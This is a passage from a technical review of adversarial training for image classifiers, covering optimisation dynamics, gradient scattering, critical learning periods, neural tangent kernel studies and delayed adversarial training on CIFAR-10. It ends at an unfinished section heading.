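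The overshoots matter more when there are many small coordinates, because the attacker can exploit all of their weights at once, even though each weight is tiny. If the example had a thousand coordinates of 0.1 instead of just one, the first update would cut the standard loss from 0.69 to 0.004 but raise the adversarial loss to about 7.1. The second update would raise the adversarial loss to about 34.

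Feng and Paudice proved a worst-case version of this effect. For any number of steps T above a certain size, they built a one-example dataset on which gradient descent cannot bring the adversarial loss below a fixed constant within T steps, whatever the step size. Large steps make the small weights overshoot, and steps small enough to avoid this make too little progress on the large coordinate. If training continues forever, the loss approaches zero but rises again infinitely often, whereas in standard logistic regression on separable data it eventually only falls. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion small coordinates, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates in total.

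A related failure can occur when the attacker and the classifier take turns choosing their best response to each other. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features, although a stable and robust pair of strategies exists.

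The early change of direction can also be far from complete. In the two-example dataset from the first section, the two runs separate at the second update, but most of the turn towards (1, 0) under adversarial training happens much later. Feng and Paudice showed that after t updates the two weights are within a constant of 4 ln t and 4 ln ln t. Ignoring the constants, the smaller weight is still 28% of the larger after a thousand updates and 19% after a million.

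### When the budget drowns the signal

In the one-weight model of Liu and colleagues, the loss is log(1 + e^{θx}) with x = 1, so training should make θ negative. With the earlier budget of 0.6, the slope jumps at θ = 0 but is positive on both sides, so gradient descent still decreases θ. With a budget of 1.2, the worst input is 2.2 for positive θ and −0.2 for negative θ, which makes the slope 1.1 just to the right of θ = 0 and −0.1 just to the left. The loss rises in both directions, so it is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

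Liu and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers with three or more classes, showing that all-zero weights minimise the adversarial loss if the budget is large enough. Such a budget must exist because an attacker can blank the image if ε is at least as large as the largest pixel value. Any linear classifier without a bias term then gives all K classes the same score, so its adversarial loss is at least ln K, which is the loss with zero weights.

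Blanking the image takes a budget far larger than 8/255, but training can fail at budgets well below that level. For two-class logistic regression, the slope of the loss at zero weights gives the exact threshold: zero weights are optimal once ε reaches the largest absolute coordinate of the average of y·x over the training set. Smaller budgets still weaken learning. When the weights are close to zero, the negative gradient for weight i is about half of the average of y·xᵢ, minus half of ε·sign(wᵢ). As ε approaches the absolute value of that average, the gradient that would build up a useful weight on pixel i shrinks to zero.

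The same thing happens under ℓ₂ attacks, which limit the total length of the perturbation. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed least-squares regression under such attacks. The worst-case error on an example is |r| + ε‖w‖, where r is the ordinary error. Let R be half the mean squared error. For Gaussian data centred on zero, averaging the squared worst-case error and differentiating gives

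$$\nabla R_{\mathrm{adv}}=(1+c\,\varepsilon\rho)\,\nabla R+\Big(\varepsilon^2+\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\rho}\Big)w,\qquad \rho=\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{2R}},\quad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with a larger learning rate, and the second pulls the weights towards zero. Sabelli proved that stochastic gradient descent on high-dimensional data behaves, up to constants, like standard least squares with a learning rate and a penalty that both change during training. The ratio ρ determines both. Near the start, ρ is small and the pull towards zero has length about 0.8ε√(2R), however small the weights are. The weights can move away from the region near zero only if the ordinary gradient is longer than this pull.

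Sabelli also showed that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the solution. In noiseless standard least squares, every error is zero at the solution, so the updates shrink to zero. But under attack, the worst-case error |r| + ε‖w‖ stays positive for every example unless the weights are zero.

### Gradient scattering

For deep networks there is no formula for the worst perturbation, but Liu and colleagues could still bound how abruptly the gradient changes. They assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth. Then for any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients of the adversarial loss satisfy

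$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constant L_θθ limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights move, and L_θx limits how fast it changes as the input moves. In standard training ε is zero, so weights that are close together have similar gradients. In adversarial training the last term of the bound remains even for very close weights, because a small change in the weights can make the worst-case input jump. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. The one-weight model reaches the bound exactly. Its L_θx is 1/2 at θ = 0, so a budget of 0.6 allows the gradient to jump by up to 0.6, which is the difference between the model's slopes of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two sides of zero.

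Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are not smooth. For these networks, the bound has two extra constants that do not depend on ε, and the term 2εL_θx is unchanged.

Scattering also weakens the usual guarantee that gradient descent converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues could only bound how often the gradient exceeds a multiple of εL_θx. This bound allows large gradients at the end of training but does not prove that they occur, so the team measured the gradient over the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10. It was almost zero in standard training, and in adversarial training it was larger for larger budgets.

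### The initial plateau

The pattern was the opposite in the first 2,000 updates. Networks trained with a small budget had larger gradients than those trained with a large budget, and their weights moved away from their starting point faster. Their error on attacked training images fell quickly, while the error with a large budget stayed high. Small networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way over their first and last 500 updates.

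Together these signs point to an initial plateau and fit the linear analysis, in which the budget cancels part of the signal near zero. The theorem about constant classifiers does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex, but their starting point is similar. For all the CIFAR-10 budgets that Liu and colleagues tried, randomly chosen weights had an average loss between 2.303 and 2.307, close to the ln 10, or 2.303, of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability.

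At the usual budget, the plateau delays learning but does not prevent it. ResNet-18 networks trained at a constant 8/255 for 200 epochs ended with a robust error of 55.0% under PGD-10, where guessing would give about 90%. The measurements do not show whether the slow start did lasting damage.

A much smaller budget is enough to separate an adversarial run from a standard one. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) found a threshold of order √(d/n) for linear regression with n examples and d inputs under ℓ₂ attacks. The two runs stay statistically indistinguishable at every update when the budget is well below this threshold, and they separate when it is well above. In the latter case, if d is comparable to n, the adversarial weights fluctuate around zero.

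Comparing whole paths is impractical for deep networks, so Xing and colleagues approximated the threshold as the largest budget at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than a standard network's loss on clean test images. For a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clean test loss was 0.184. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at a budget of 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so the threshold is about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual budget. They also searched for paths of low clean loss between a standard network and adversarially trained ones, and found that networks trained with larger budgets lay outside the standard network's basin. Both tests use networks from after epoch 100, so they show that the runs separate but not how early in training this happens.

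### Dead layers

The plateau is permanent in some networks. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every training image. It then outputs zero for all of them and its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent stops changing its incoming weights. Adversarial training encourages dead units because a perturbation cannot change a constant output.

A few dead units do little harm, but if every unit in a layer is dead for every training image, the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning. The layers after it receive the same input for every image, so the network produces the same output for every image. Liu and colleagues observed this mainly in narrow networks with large perturbation budgets, since a layer with few units is more likely to lose all of them.

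In their MNIST experiments, with a budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a small convolutional network with 32 and 64 channels in its two convolutional layers trained successfully. Narrower versions, with 8 and 16 channels or 4 and 8, did not converge at a constant budget, but they did when the budget rose gradually from zero. So the narrower networks could represent a robust classifier, but gradient descent did not find one when the budget was constant.

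Shortcut connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the signal a way around a dead layer. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) proved that random networks without shortcuts are generally not trainable with adversarial examples, though greater width eases the problem. For practical networks, this is a tendency rather than a strict rule. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG network with 13 convolutional layers and no shortcuts at 8/255, and its robust error was only about one percentage point higher than that of ResNet-18. Its clean error was much higher, at 28.3% against 18.6%.

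### Attacks on random weights

The evidence suggests that PGD works on random weights, so the slow start is probably not due to useless training examples. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that gradient-based attacks succeed quickly on a wide two-layer network with random weights, if the attack's budget and step size are small. Their proof is for ℓ₂ attacks, a squared loss, and a smooth version of ReLU.

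In the proof, the attack starts from a random point. The gradient never vanishes inside the budget, so each step raises the loss until the attack reaches the boundary. The boundary has no saddle points (flat spots that are neither peaks nor valleys), and the attack is very unlikely to get stuck near the points of lowest loss, so it ends close to a local maximum. When the budget is below a certain size, the boundary has only one local maximum, which must be the worst perturbation overall.

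All this works because the gradient with respect to the image hardly changes within a small perturbation budget. Deeper networks have a similar property at the start of training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that a deep ReLU network with random weights is very likely to be nearly linear in a fairly large region around an input. The closer a network is to linear within the budget, the closer a single FGSM step comes to the worst case, so extra attack steps should add little in the first updates.

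Deng and colleagues also followed the attack during adversarial training on MNIST, starting it near points of low loss, where escape is hardest. Escape was still easy after a few epochs but much harder after many. They expected this, because the gradient that guides the attack shrinks as the network fits its training data. For this test they rescaled the images to a tenth of their usual range, and the attack was harder on images with a larger range.

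As a network becomes less linear, extra attack steps also change which perturbations the attack finds. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* that a multi-step attack strengthens the perturbation in the directions where the loss curves most as the image changes. Without the sign function and the projection, each step multiplies the perturbation built up along a direction by 1 + αλ, where α is the attack's step size and λ is the curvature in that direction, and then adds a new contribution. With αλ = 0.5, ten steps produce a perturbation about 11 times as large as in a direction with no curvature and the same initial gradient.

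A later version of this analysis, *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), concludes that adversarial training gives much more influence to examples with large gradients and makes the weights more likely to oscillate. This conclusion relies on an approximation in a simple setting. Because randomly initialized networks are nearly linear, the amplification should be weak in the first updates and grow later.

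### Sharpness rises, then falls

Sharpness also behaves similarly in standard and adversarial training at first, but differently later. In adversarial training, Feng and Paudice saw the same initial rise that Cohen and colleagues had found in standard training. The sharpness then oscillated and gradually declined to well below 2/η, whereas in standard training it hovers near that value. The loss began to oscillate at about the same time, but continued to fall overall.

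They tested a fully connected network, a small convolutional network, a residual network with nine blocks, and a vision transformer, each with fewer than a million weights. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. These budgets were smaller than usual because the aim was to study training rather than to reach high robust accuracy. The decline also appeared with ℓ₂ attacks, with PGD instead of FGSM, with 600 or 800 images, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

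The decline in sharpness depends on perturbations aimed at the current weights. Feng and Paudice tested whether changing the images at every update, as adversarial training does, was enough to cause it. They trained the convolutional network on images with small random perturbations that changed each time, and its sharpness behaved as in standard training.

They also proved that a similar decline occurs in a model with two weights, x and y. The model outputs (x + δ)y, where δ is the attacker's perturbation, and the target is zero. It is trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without an attacker, every point with xy = 0 has zero loss. From the starting points they studied, gradient descent ends at x = 0 with a large y, where the sharpness is y², just below 2/η.

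An attacker with budget c can shift such a solution. At x = 0 the output becomes ±cy, so the loss is no longer zero. Removing the loss requires shrinking y to zero, and while the errors are small, each update multiplies y by 1 − η(|x| + c)². Training then ends near a point (x, 0) with a small x, where the sharpness is (|x| + c)². With x = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the sharpness is 0.04, far below 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01.

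This model depends on the weight x and the input perturbation δ only through their sum. Any solution that is very sensitive to small changes in x is therefore equally sensitive to small changes in δ, and adversarial training removes such solutions. In a deep network the two kinds of sensitivity are less tightly linked, and Feng and Paudice do not establish the general mechanism.

### Why another study found sharper minima

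Liu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They computed the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of training, and found that the networks ended in sharper minima when the budget was larger. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy | mean squared error |
| Optimiser | small batches, with momentum | full batch, no momentum |
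| Step size | 0.1, cut tenfold after epochs 100 and 150 | constant |
| Largest CIFAR-10 budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Sharpness measured | at the end of training | throughout training |

The choice of loss probably matters most. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This curvature is 0.21 when p is 0.7 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, which is why growing confidence lowers the sharpness late in standard training. An adversarially trained network stays less confident on attacked images, so its sharpness falls less. This alone could make minima look sharper at larger perturbation budgets. With mean squared error, the curvature with respect to the output is constant, so this effect disappears.

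Liu and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier that can separate the data despite the attack, the curvature at fixed weights increases with the budget. The proof uses the same factor, p(1 − p), which rises because a larger budget lowers the margin.

Their correction for scale, which divides the eigenvalues by the average loss at random weights, does not remove this effect. On CIFAR-10 that average differs by less than 0.2% between budgets, so dividing by it barely changes how the budgets compare. It also cannot correct for confidence that the networks gain during training.

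The step size may have widened the gap. Cohen and colleagues found that when they cut the step size of a standard run whose sharpness had reached 2/η, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. Liu and colleagues' schedule cut the step size a hundredfold in total, which raises the 2/η limit a hundredfold. The limit holds exactly only for full-batch training, and with small batches the sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value. All their budgets shared the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the differences between budgets, but it allowed larger differences to develop.

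Normalisation layers are a less likely cause of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used batch normalisation, while Feng and Paudice used other kinds in their residual network and transformer. But Feng and Paudice also saw sharpness decline in their fully connected and convolutional networks, which have no normalisation layers. Repeating their runs with only the loss changed to cross-entropy would show how much of the disagreement comes from the loss.

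## The view that the first epochs build the features robustness rests on

Two runs that separate at the second update can still end up equally robust. Researchers who doubt this argue that a network forms its main features in the first epochs and changes them little afterwards, so later adversarial training can't fully replace features that formed without it. Experiments with blurred images support the idea that early training has lasting effects. Experiments with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a correction on one image carries over to others, connect this idea to robustness.

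### Critical learning periods

A kitten can permanently lose vision in an eye that stays covered early in life. Biologists call the time when this can happen a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in artificial networks.

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first t₀ epochs. To blur an image, they shrank it to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it back to 32 × 32, which removes fine detail but keeps rough shapes and colours. They then trained on the sharp images for another 160 epochs, whatever the value of t₀, so a low final accuracy can't be due to less training on sharp images.

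The networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. When it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower than without blur, with up to three times the error. Another experiment applied 40 epochs of blur starting at different times. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while test accuracy was still rising quickly, and blur introduced later had little or no effect. The early period in these experiments therefore covers the first few dozen epochs, and the networks were not most sensitive at its very start.

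Many other early changes did no lasting harm. Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or with the class labels swapped, soon caught up after the switch to normal data. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred images, unlike noise, contain some information about real images, but lead the network to learn that fine detail doesn't exist.

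The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with a different optimiser, and with a constant learning rate. It was stronger in networks with more layers.

To study the cause, Achille and colleagues tracked the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. They summarised it by its trace:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\big\|^2$$

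Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y, and the labels in the average come from the network's own predictions. The trace rose steeply at first and fell once test accuracy began to level off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. This is only a correlation, and the learning rate was falling over the same epochs.

In networks trained on sharp images, the middle layers had the highest Fisher information. Training on blurred images shifted the peak to the top layer, where the network was mostly memorising labels. When the blur ended early, the middle layers regained their importance, but when it ended late, the balance between the layers hardly changed.

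### From blurred images to attacks

These experiments tested damaged images rather than attacks, and they measured clean accuracy. Applying them to robustness means treating clean images as the damaged data and adversarial images as the normal data. If the analogy holds, a network that trains on clean images for too long will never become as robust as one that trained on adversarial images from the start.

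The finding that blurring images did lasting damage, while flipping them did not, supports the comparison. Blur changes small-scale pixel patterns, whereas a flip leaves most of them intact. Adversarial perturbations also change small-scale patterns, so switching from clean to adversarial images is more like removing a blur than undoing a flip.

But blurring removes information that the network needs later, so a network that starts on blurred images has to discover features it has never seen. Clean images contain both the robust and the non-robust features, so a network that starts on them has to stop using some features instead.

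### Critical periods in linear networks

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) found similar effects in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each layer of a deep linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so units can't die. Kleinman and colleagues gave the network two parallel pathways to imitate two eyes, and added their outputs. They then stopped one pathway from learning for a while.

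Suppose that a feature has strength s in the data, and that the pathways contribute a and b towards it. If each pathway has D layers of equal strength, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{da}{dt}\propto a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-a-b),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}\propto b^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-a-b)$$

Both pathways share the factor s − a − b, the part of the feature that the network has yet to learn. If a reaches s while the other pathway can't learn, this factor is zero and that pathway has nothing left to learn. Depth matters because it changes the exponent. With two layers the exponent is 1, so both contributions grow by the same percentage and their ratio stays fixed. With four layers it is 1.5, so a pathway that is 100 times ahead grows ten times as fast in percentage terms, which widens its lead.

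In simulations of four-layer networks, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs caused the other to learn every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned. A block from epoch 750 to epoch 900 had almost no effect.

The two contributions still add up to s, so the network computes the same function with or without the early block. The block changed where the network stored the features, but not how well it performed. In a separate experiment on filling in missing matrix entries, Kleinman and colleagues found lasting damage to performance. Training on one matrix first could worsen the results on another, especially in deeper networks. This happened when features from the first matrix were good enough to explain the known entries of the second, which left no error to correct.

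Adversarial training partly removes that obstacle. Even if non-robust features fit the clean images perfectly, they fail on attacked ones, so the loss jumps when the attacks begin and the network has a large error to correct. The linear model therefore gives less reason to expect permanent damage from starting on clean images than from other kinds of early training.

### How permanent the damage is

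The damage from blurred images is also less permanent than it first appeared. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a ResNet-18 and found the same loss of accuracy. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% every epoch, so it is about 0.016 after 60 epochs and 0.0014 after 140. A network that first sees sharp images at epoch 140 therefore has to correct its features with a learning rate about seventy times smaller than the one it started with.

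When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the end of the damaged period, the gap in accuracy almost disappeared. Smaller resets helped less, and a reset to a value below the original schedule widened the gap. The same reset eliminated the gap for networks that had first trained on only 1,000 images, which also end up less accurate without it.

Achille and colleagues found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the whole cause. But a constant rate, such as the 0.001 in Pawlak's constant-rate runs, may be too low to move the network away from its early features. Both results make sense if a network can replace its early features only by taking large steps. If so, a network that switches late to adversarial images might end up with poor robustness because of the learning rate at the switch, even if its features could still change.

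Some networks show no critical period. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that the effect did not arise under typical training, although making the weights harder to change partway through could produce it.

More practical work tries to find the epoch at which the special early phase of training ends. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch, and reduced the number of copies once the weights stopped turning quickly away from their initial direction. This cut training time by up to 59.67% with little loss of accuracy. The result shows that the extra copies add little late in training, but not that a network would do worse if they were introduced only then. A critical period for adversarial examples would require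 that kind of harm from introducing them late.

### A robust kernel after ten epochs

Loo and colleagues provide the best evidence for the view, because their experiment uses attacks and separates a network's features from its predictions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255. After t epochs (t from 0 to 100), they froze the features and switched to centred training on clean images, in which the model inherits only those features.

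They first measured how the kernel changed over 100 epochs of standard and adversarial training. In both cases it came close to its final form within 30 epochs, but the two final kernels were different. The adversarial kernel had a higher effective rank and less specialisation, which suggests that the classes share more features. When they switched a standard run to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start. The standard kernel was therefore probably closer to the adversarial one than to the kernel of the random starting weights.

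After 100 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had a robust accuracy of 51.77%. Networks with only ten adversarial epochs, followed by centred training on clean images, reached 62.09%. Clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between the two groups. The ten-epoch networks had a robust accuracy of 48.73% when they switched to clean images, so they gained more than 13 points without further adversarial training.

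Features from later checkpoints did worse. Centred training from epoch 100 gave 55.46%, still slightly above the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 27.35% for centred training and 24.42% for the ordinary network. Loo and colleagues suggest that at the peak, around epoch 10, the features already suit the task but the network has not yet fully fitted the training images.

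The pattern held at the usual budget of 8/255, though the kernel took longer to settle than at 4/255. The centred networks reached 49.15% and the ordinary ones 35.80%. Robust overfitting had lowered the ordinary networks' robust accuracy by the end of training, and 35.80% is low for a ResNet-18 at this budget. The ResNet-18 networks of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, reached about 45% under PGD-10 after 200 epochs. The two studies differ in training length and attack settings, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of the 13-point gain may reflect the weak baseline.

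Loo and colleagues also visualised the features in each kernel by optimising images to match its four leading eigenvectors. The images looked like noise with random weights and showed little more than edges after standard training. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled objects from different classes. This is evidence that the two kinds of training produce different features, and it doesn't depend on measuring robust accuracy. However, it comes from the end of training, not from epoch 10.

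Taken at face value, the experiment shows that ten epochs of adversarial training are enough to produce robust features. The view depends on the stronger claim that robust features form only if those epochs include adversarial examples. Testing this claim requires examining networks that began with standard training.

### Robust features from standard training

Loo and colleagues built centred models on three kinds of frozen features and trained them on either clean or adversarial images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 4/255, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it.

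| Source of the frozen features | Second stage on clean images | Second stage on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 34.11% / 0.00% | 10.46% / 6.27% |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06% / 41.41% | 84.85% / 76.15% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% / 55.46% | 81.23% / 57.50% |

The highest robust accuracy in the paper, 76.15%, came from features learned without adversarial examples. That is more than 24 points above ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy was also higher. Results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. When the features came from adversarial training, further adversarial training added only about two points.

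The random features failed, which means a network has to learn features before it can become robust. But according to these results, it can learn them through standard training. The features came from epoch 100, so the experiment doesn't show how early they formed.

Loo and colleagues have no firm explanation for the result. They suggest that a network does better if it learns the overall structure of the data first and adjusts to small perturbations afterwards. They also suggest that adversarial training is more stable when only a linear classifier has to change.

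Even without adversarial images in either stage, centred models on standard features reached 41.41% robust accuracy, although this figure varied a lot between runs. The standard network had essentially none. Loo and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the network's output as a sum of contributions from every stage of training. The early kernels are not robust, but they do most of the fitting. By about epoch 30, when the kernel has become more robust, little is left to fit. Centred training discards the early contributions and starts again with the later features.

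This explanation also makes the first epochs of standard training important, but for a different reason than the view proposes. The predictions they leave behind would harm robustness, while the features themselves keep improving.

### What happens when the features can move

Features are not frozen in a real network, so Loo and colleagues repeated the second stage from the epoch-10 adversarial checkpoint with all the weights free to change. They still subtracted the checkpoint's output and trained on clean images.

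| Second stage from epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, normalisation averages fixed | Robust accuracy, averages updating |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, frozen features | 62.09% | 19.45% |
| All weights free, learning rate 0.0001 | 44.99% | 20.91% |
| All weights free, learning rate 0.01 | 44.39% | 14.28% |

With fixed batch-normalisation averages, letting the features move lowered robustness by about 17 points and left the networks less robust than the checkpoint they started from. The kernel moved only a short distance, 0.014 at the lower learning rate and 0.029 at the higher one. So the robustness of the centred models depends on keeping the features almost exactly as they were.

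With updating averages, clean accuracy collapsed in all three cases, so the low robust accuracy is poor evidence about robust features in particular.

The 17 lost points also don't show that early robust features disappear in normal adversarial training. The second stage trained on clean images, which rewards a return to non-robust features, whereas continued adversarial training would penalise it. The experiment does show that the 62.09% came from an unusual kind of model, and that an ordinary network with the same first ten epochs can't be expected to match it.

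### Whether PGD works on centred networks

All these robust accuracies come from PGD, which is unproven against centred networks, so they may be too high.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows how large the error can be. An image classifier with an extra network placed in front of it resisted both PGD and the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Random mixtures of such models came close to the best published AutoAttack results, but their accuracy was virtually zero under adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the model's design.

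The output of a centred model built from a ReLU network can jump as the image changes, and PGD could miss attacks that use these jumps. Take a single ReLU unit with weights (1, 0), and suppose that the second stage of training changes the weights by (0, 1). The centred model then outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and zero when x₁ is negative. For the image (0.01, 0.5) the output is 0.5, and lowering x₁ by 0.02 makes it drop to zero. But the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero on both sides of the jump, so PGD doesn't change x₁ and misses the attack. An ordinary ReLU network has no such jumps, because its output changes continuously with the image. The example shows only that PGD could fail, since a ResNet-18 has many thousands of units and each jump may be small.

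Adversarial images made for centred networks were much less effective against fully trained ordinary networks than images made for ordinary or linearised ones. Loo and colleagues conclude that centred networks may use different features, but the images would also transfer poorly if PGD had found only weak perturbations. However, PGD reduced the centred model with random features to 0.00% accuracy, so centring does not block the attack in every case.

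Better tests would be easy to run. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, could find such jumps. In Croce and Hein's tests, it alone gave a lower robust accuracy for 17 of 49 models than the original papers had reported. Researchers could also attack an ordinary network and try the resulting images on the centred one. No later study appears to have tested centred networks with adaptive attacks.

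Until someone does, the figures of 62.09% and 76.15% have the same uncertainty. If both are roughly right, robust features can form under standard training as well as in ten adversarial epochs. If PGD inflated both, the accuracy results are weak evidence about features. PGD may have failed on the standard features and worked on the adversarial ones, in which case the view could still be right, but there is no direct evidence for this.

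### How early the kernel settles

The kernel measurements avoid this problem because they don't require attacking a centred network. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) independently found that the kernel settles early in adversarial training.

They began with infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed, and treated each eigenvector of the kernel as a separate feature. With a squared loss, the network has learned this fraction of a feature with eigenvalue λ after time t:

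$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

If ηλ is 0.1 for one feature and 0.001 for another, the network has learned 86% of the stronger feature and 2% of the weaker one by t = 20. Tsilivis and Kempe tested each feature as a classifier on clean images and on images attacked with FGSM. On MNIST and on a car-versus-plane task, the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so a network learns them first even in standard training.

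This supports the idea that robust features form early, but weakens the claim that their formation requires adversarial examples. But having robust features is not enough. When the researchers kept only the most robust features of a standard kernel, they got some robustness on the two-class task, but on all ten MNIST digits they could not get a useful classifier that was also robust.

Tsilivis and Kempe then followed the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In adversarial training, with twenty-step PGD and a budget of 8/255, the kernel rotated faster and further than in standard training, and after a few epochs it almost stopped changing. In standard training, the kernel kept growing and became orders of magnitude larger. The 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for more of the kernel's weight in adversarial training than in standard training, which they interpret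 as a stronger reliance on robust features.

That is compatible with the higher effective rank that Loo and colleagues found. A high effective rank means that a kernel spreads over many directions, but the two measures can rise together. For example, suppose one kernel has one eigenvalue of 50 and fifty of 1, and a second has ten eigenvalues of 10. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 98% of the sum of squares in the first kernel and 10% in the second, yet the first also has the higher effective rank, 14.1 against 10.

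If the adversarial kernel is fixed after a few epochs, the rest of training should work as well in a linear model with frozen features as in the ordinary network. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by linearising their network after 0, 25 and 50 epochs and continuing with adversarial training. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with the ordinary network. The earlier they froze the features, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. So the small changes after the first epochs still matter for robustness.

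### A second period of change

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the kernel can also start changing again. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed rapidly in the first ten epochs, then hardly at all until epoch 100. It changed sharply again after the first cut in the learning rate and kept doing so until the end of training.

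Loo and colleagues stopped training at epoch 100, and Tsilivis and Kempe kept the learning rate constant, so neither group could have seen this later change under the schedule Li and colleagues used. The long quiet period may therefore reflect the learning rate more than features that have become permanent. The difference in effective rank between robust and standard networks was also temporary. After the learning rate fell, standard and PGD training led to similar effective ranks.

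Li and colleagues also compared the kernels that different training methods produced. The kernels were nearly the same during the first period of change and became very different only after the cut in the learning rate. If adversarial examples shaped the features mainly in the first epochs, the kernels should have differed clearly from early on.

Loo and colleagues had found different kernels for standard and adversarial training well before epoch 100. But in their run that switched at epoch 50, the kernel changed only slightly compared with its initial movement. The two teams may therefore disagree less than it seems, since one may call kernels nearly the same when the other would call them different. The size of the perturbation budget can't explain the disagreement, because Loo and colleagues used the smaller budget in their main experiments, which should make the kernels more alike.

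Kernel distances are also limited evidence of performance. Li and colleagues trained networks from two different distributions of random starting weights, and the networks ended with different kernels but similar accuracy. A network can apparently reach the same robustness with more than one set of features.

Replacing the early adversarial images with clean ones tests this view directly. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) had already proposed this kind of delayed adversarial training. Using a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting, Li and colleagues trained one network on adversarial images for all 200 epochs, and others on clean images for the first 100. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 50.50% with adversarial images throughout and 49.02% with the clean start. The difference of about 1.5 points is far smaller than we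 would expect if the first epochs built the features robustness depends on.

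## The view that adversarial examples can wait until later in training

The small loss of robustness that Li and colleagues found after 100 clean epochs suggests that most of the computation in early attacks is wasted. Some researchers therefore recommend starting adversarial training without any attacks. How much this saves depends on the share s of epochs that are clean and on how many times longer an adversarial epoch takes than a clean one, r. Training time falls by the fraction

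$$s\Big(1-\frac{1}{r}\Big)$$

Li and colleagues needed 90 seconds for an adversarial epoch with PGD-10 and 25 seconds for a clean one, so r, the ratio of the two, was 3.6. Making half the epochs clean cut training time by 36%.

### Attacking the finished network with old weights

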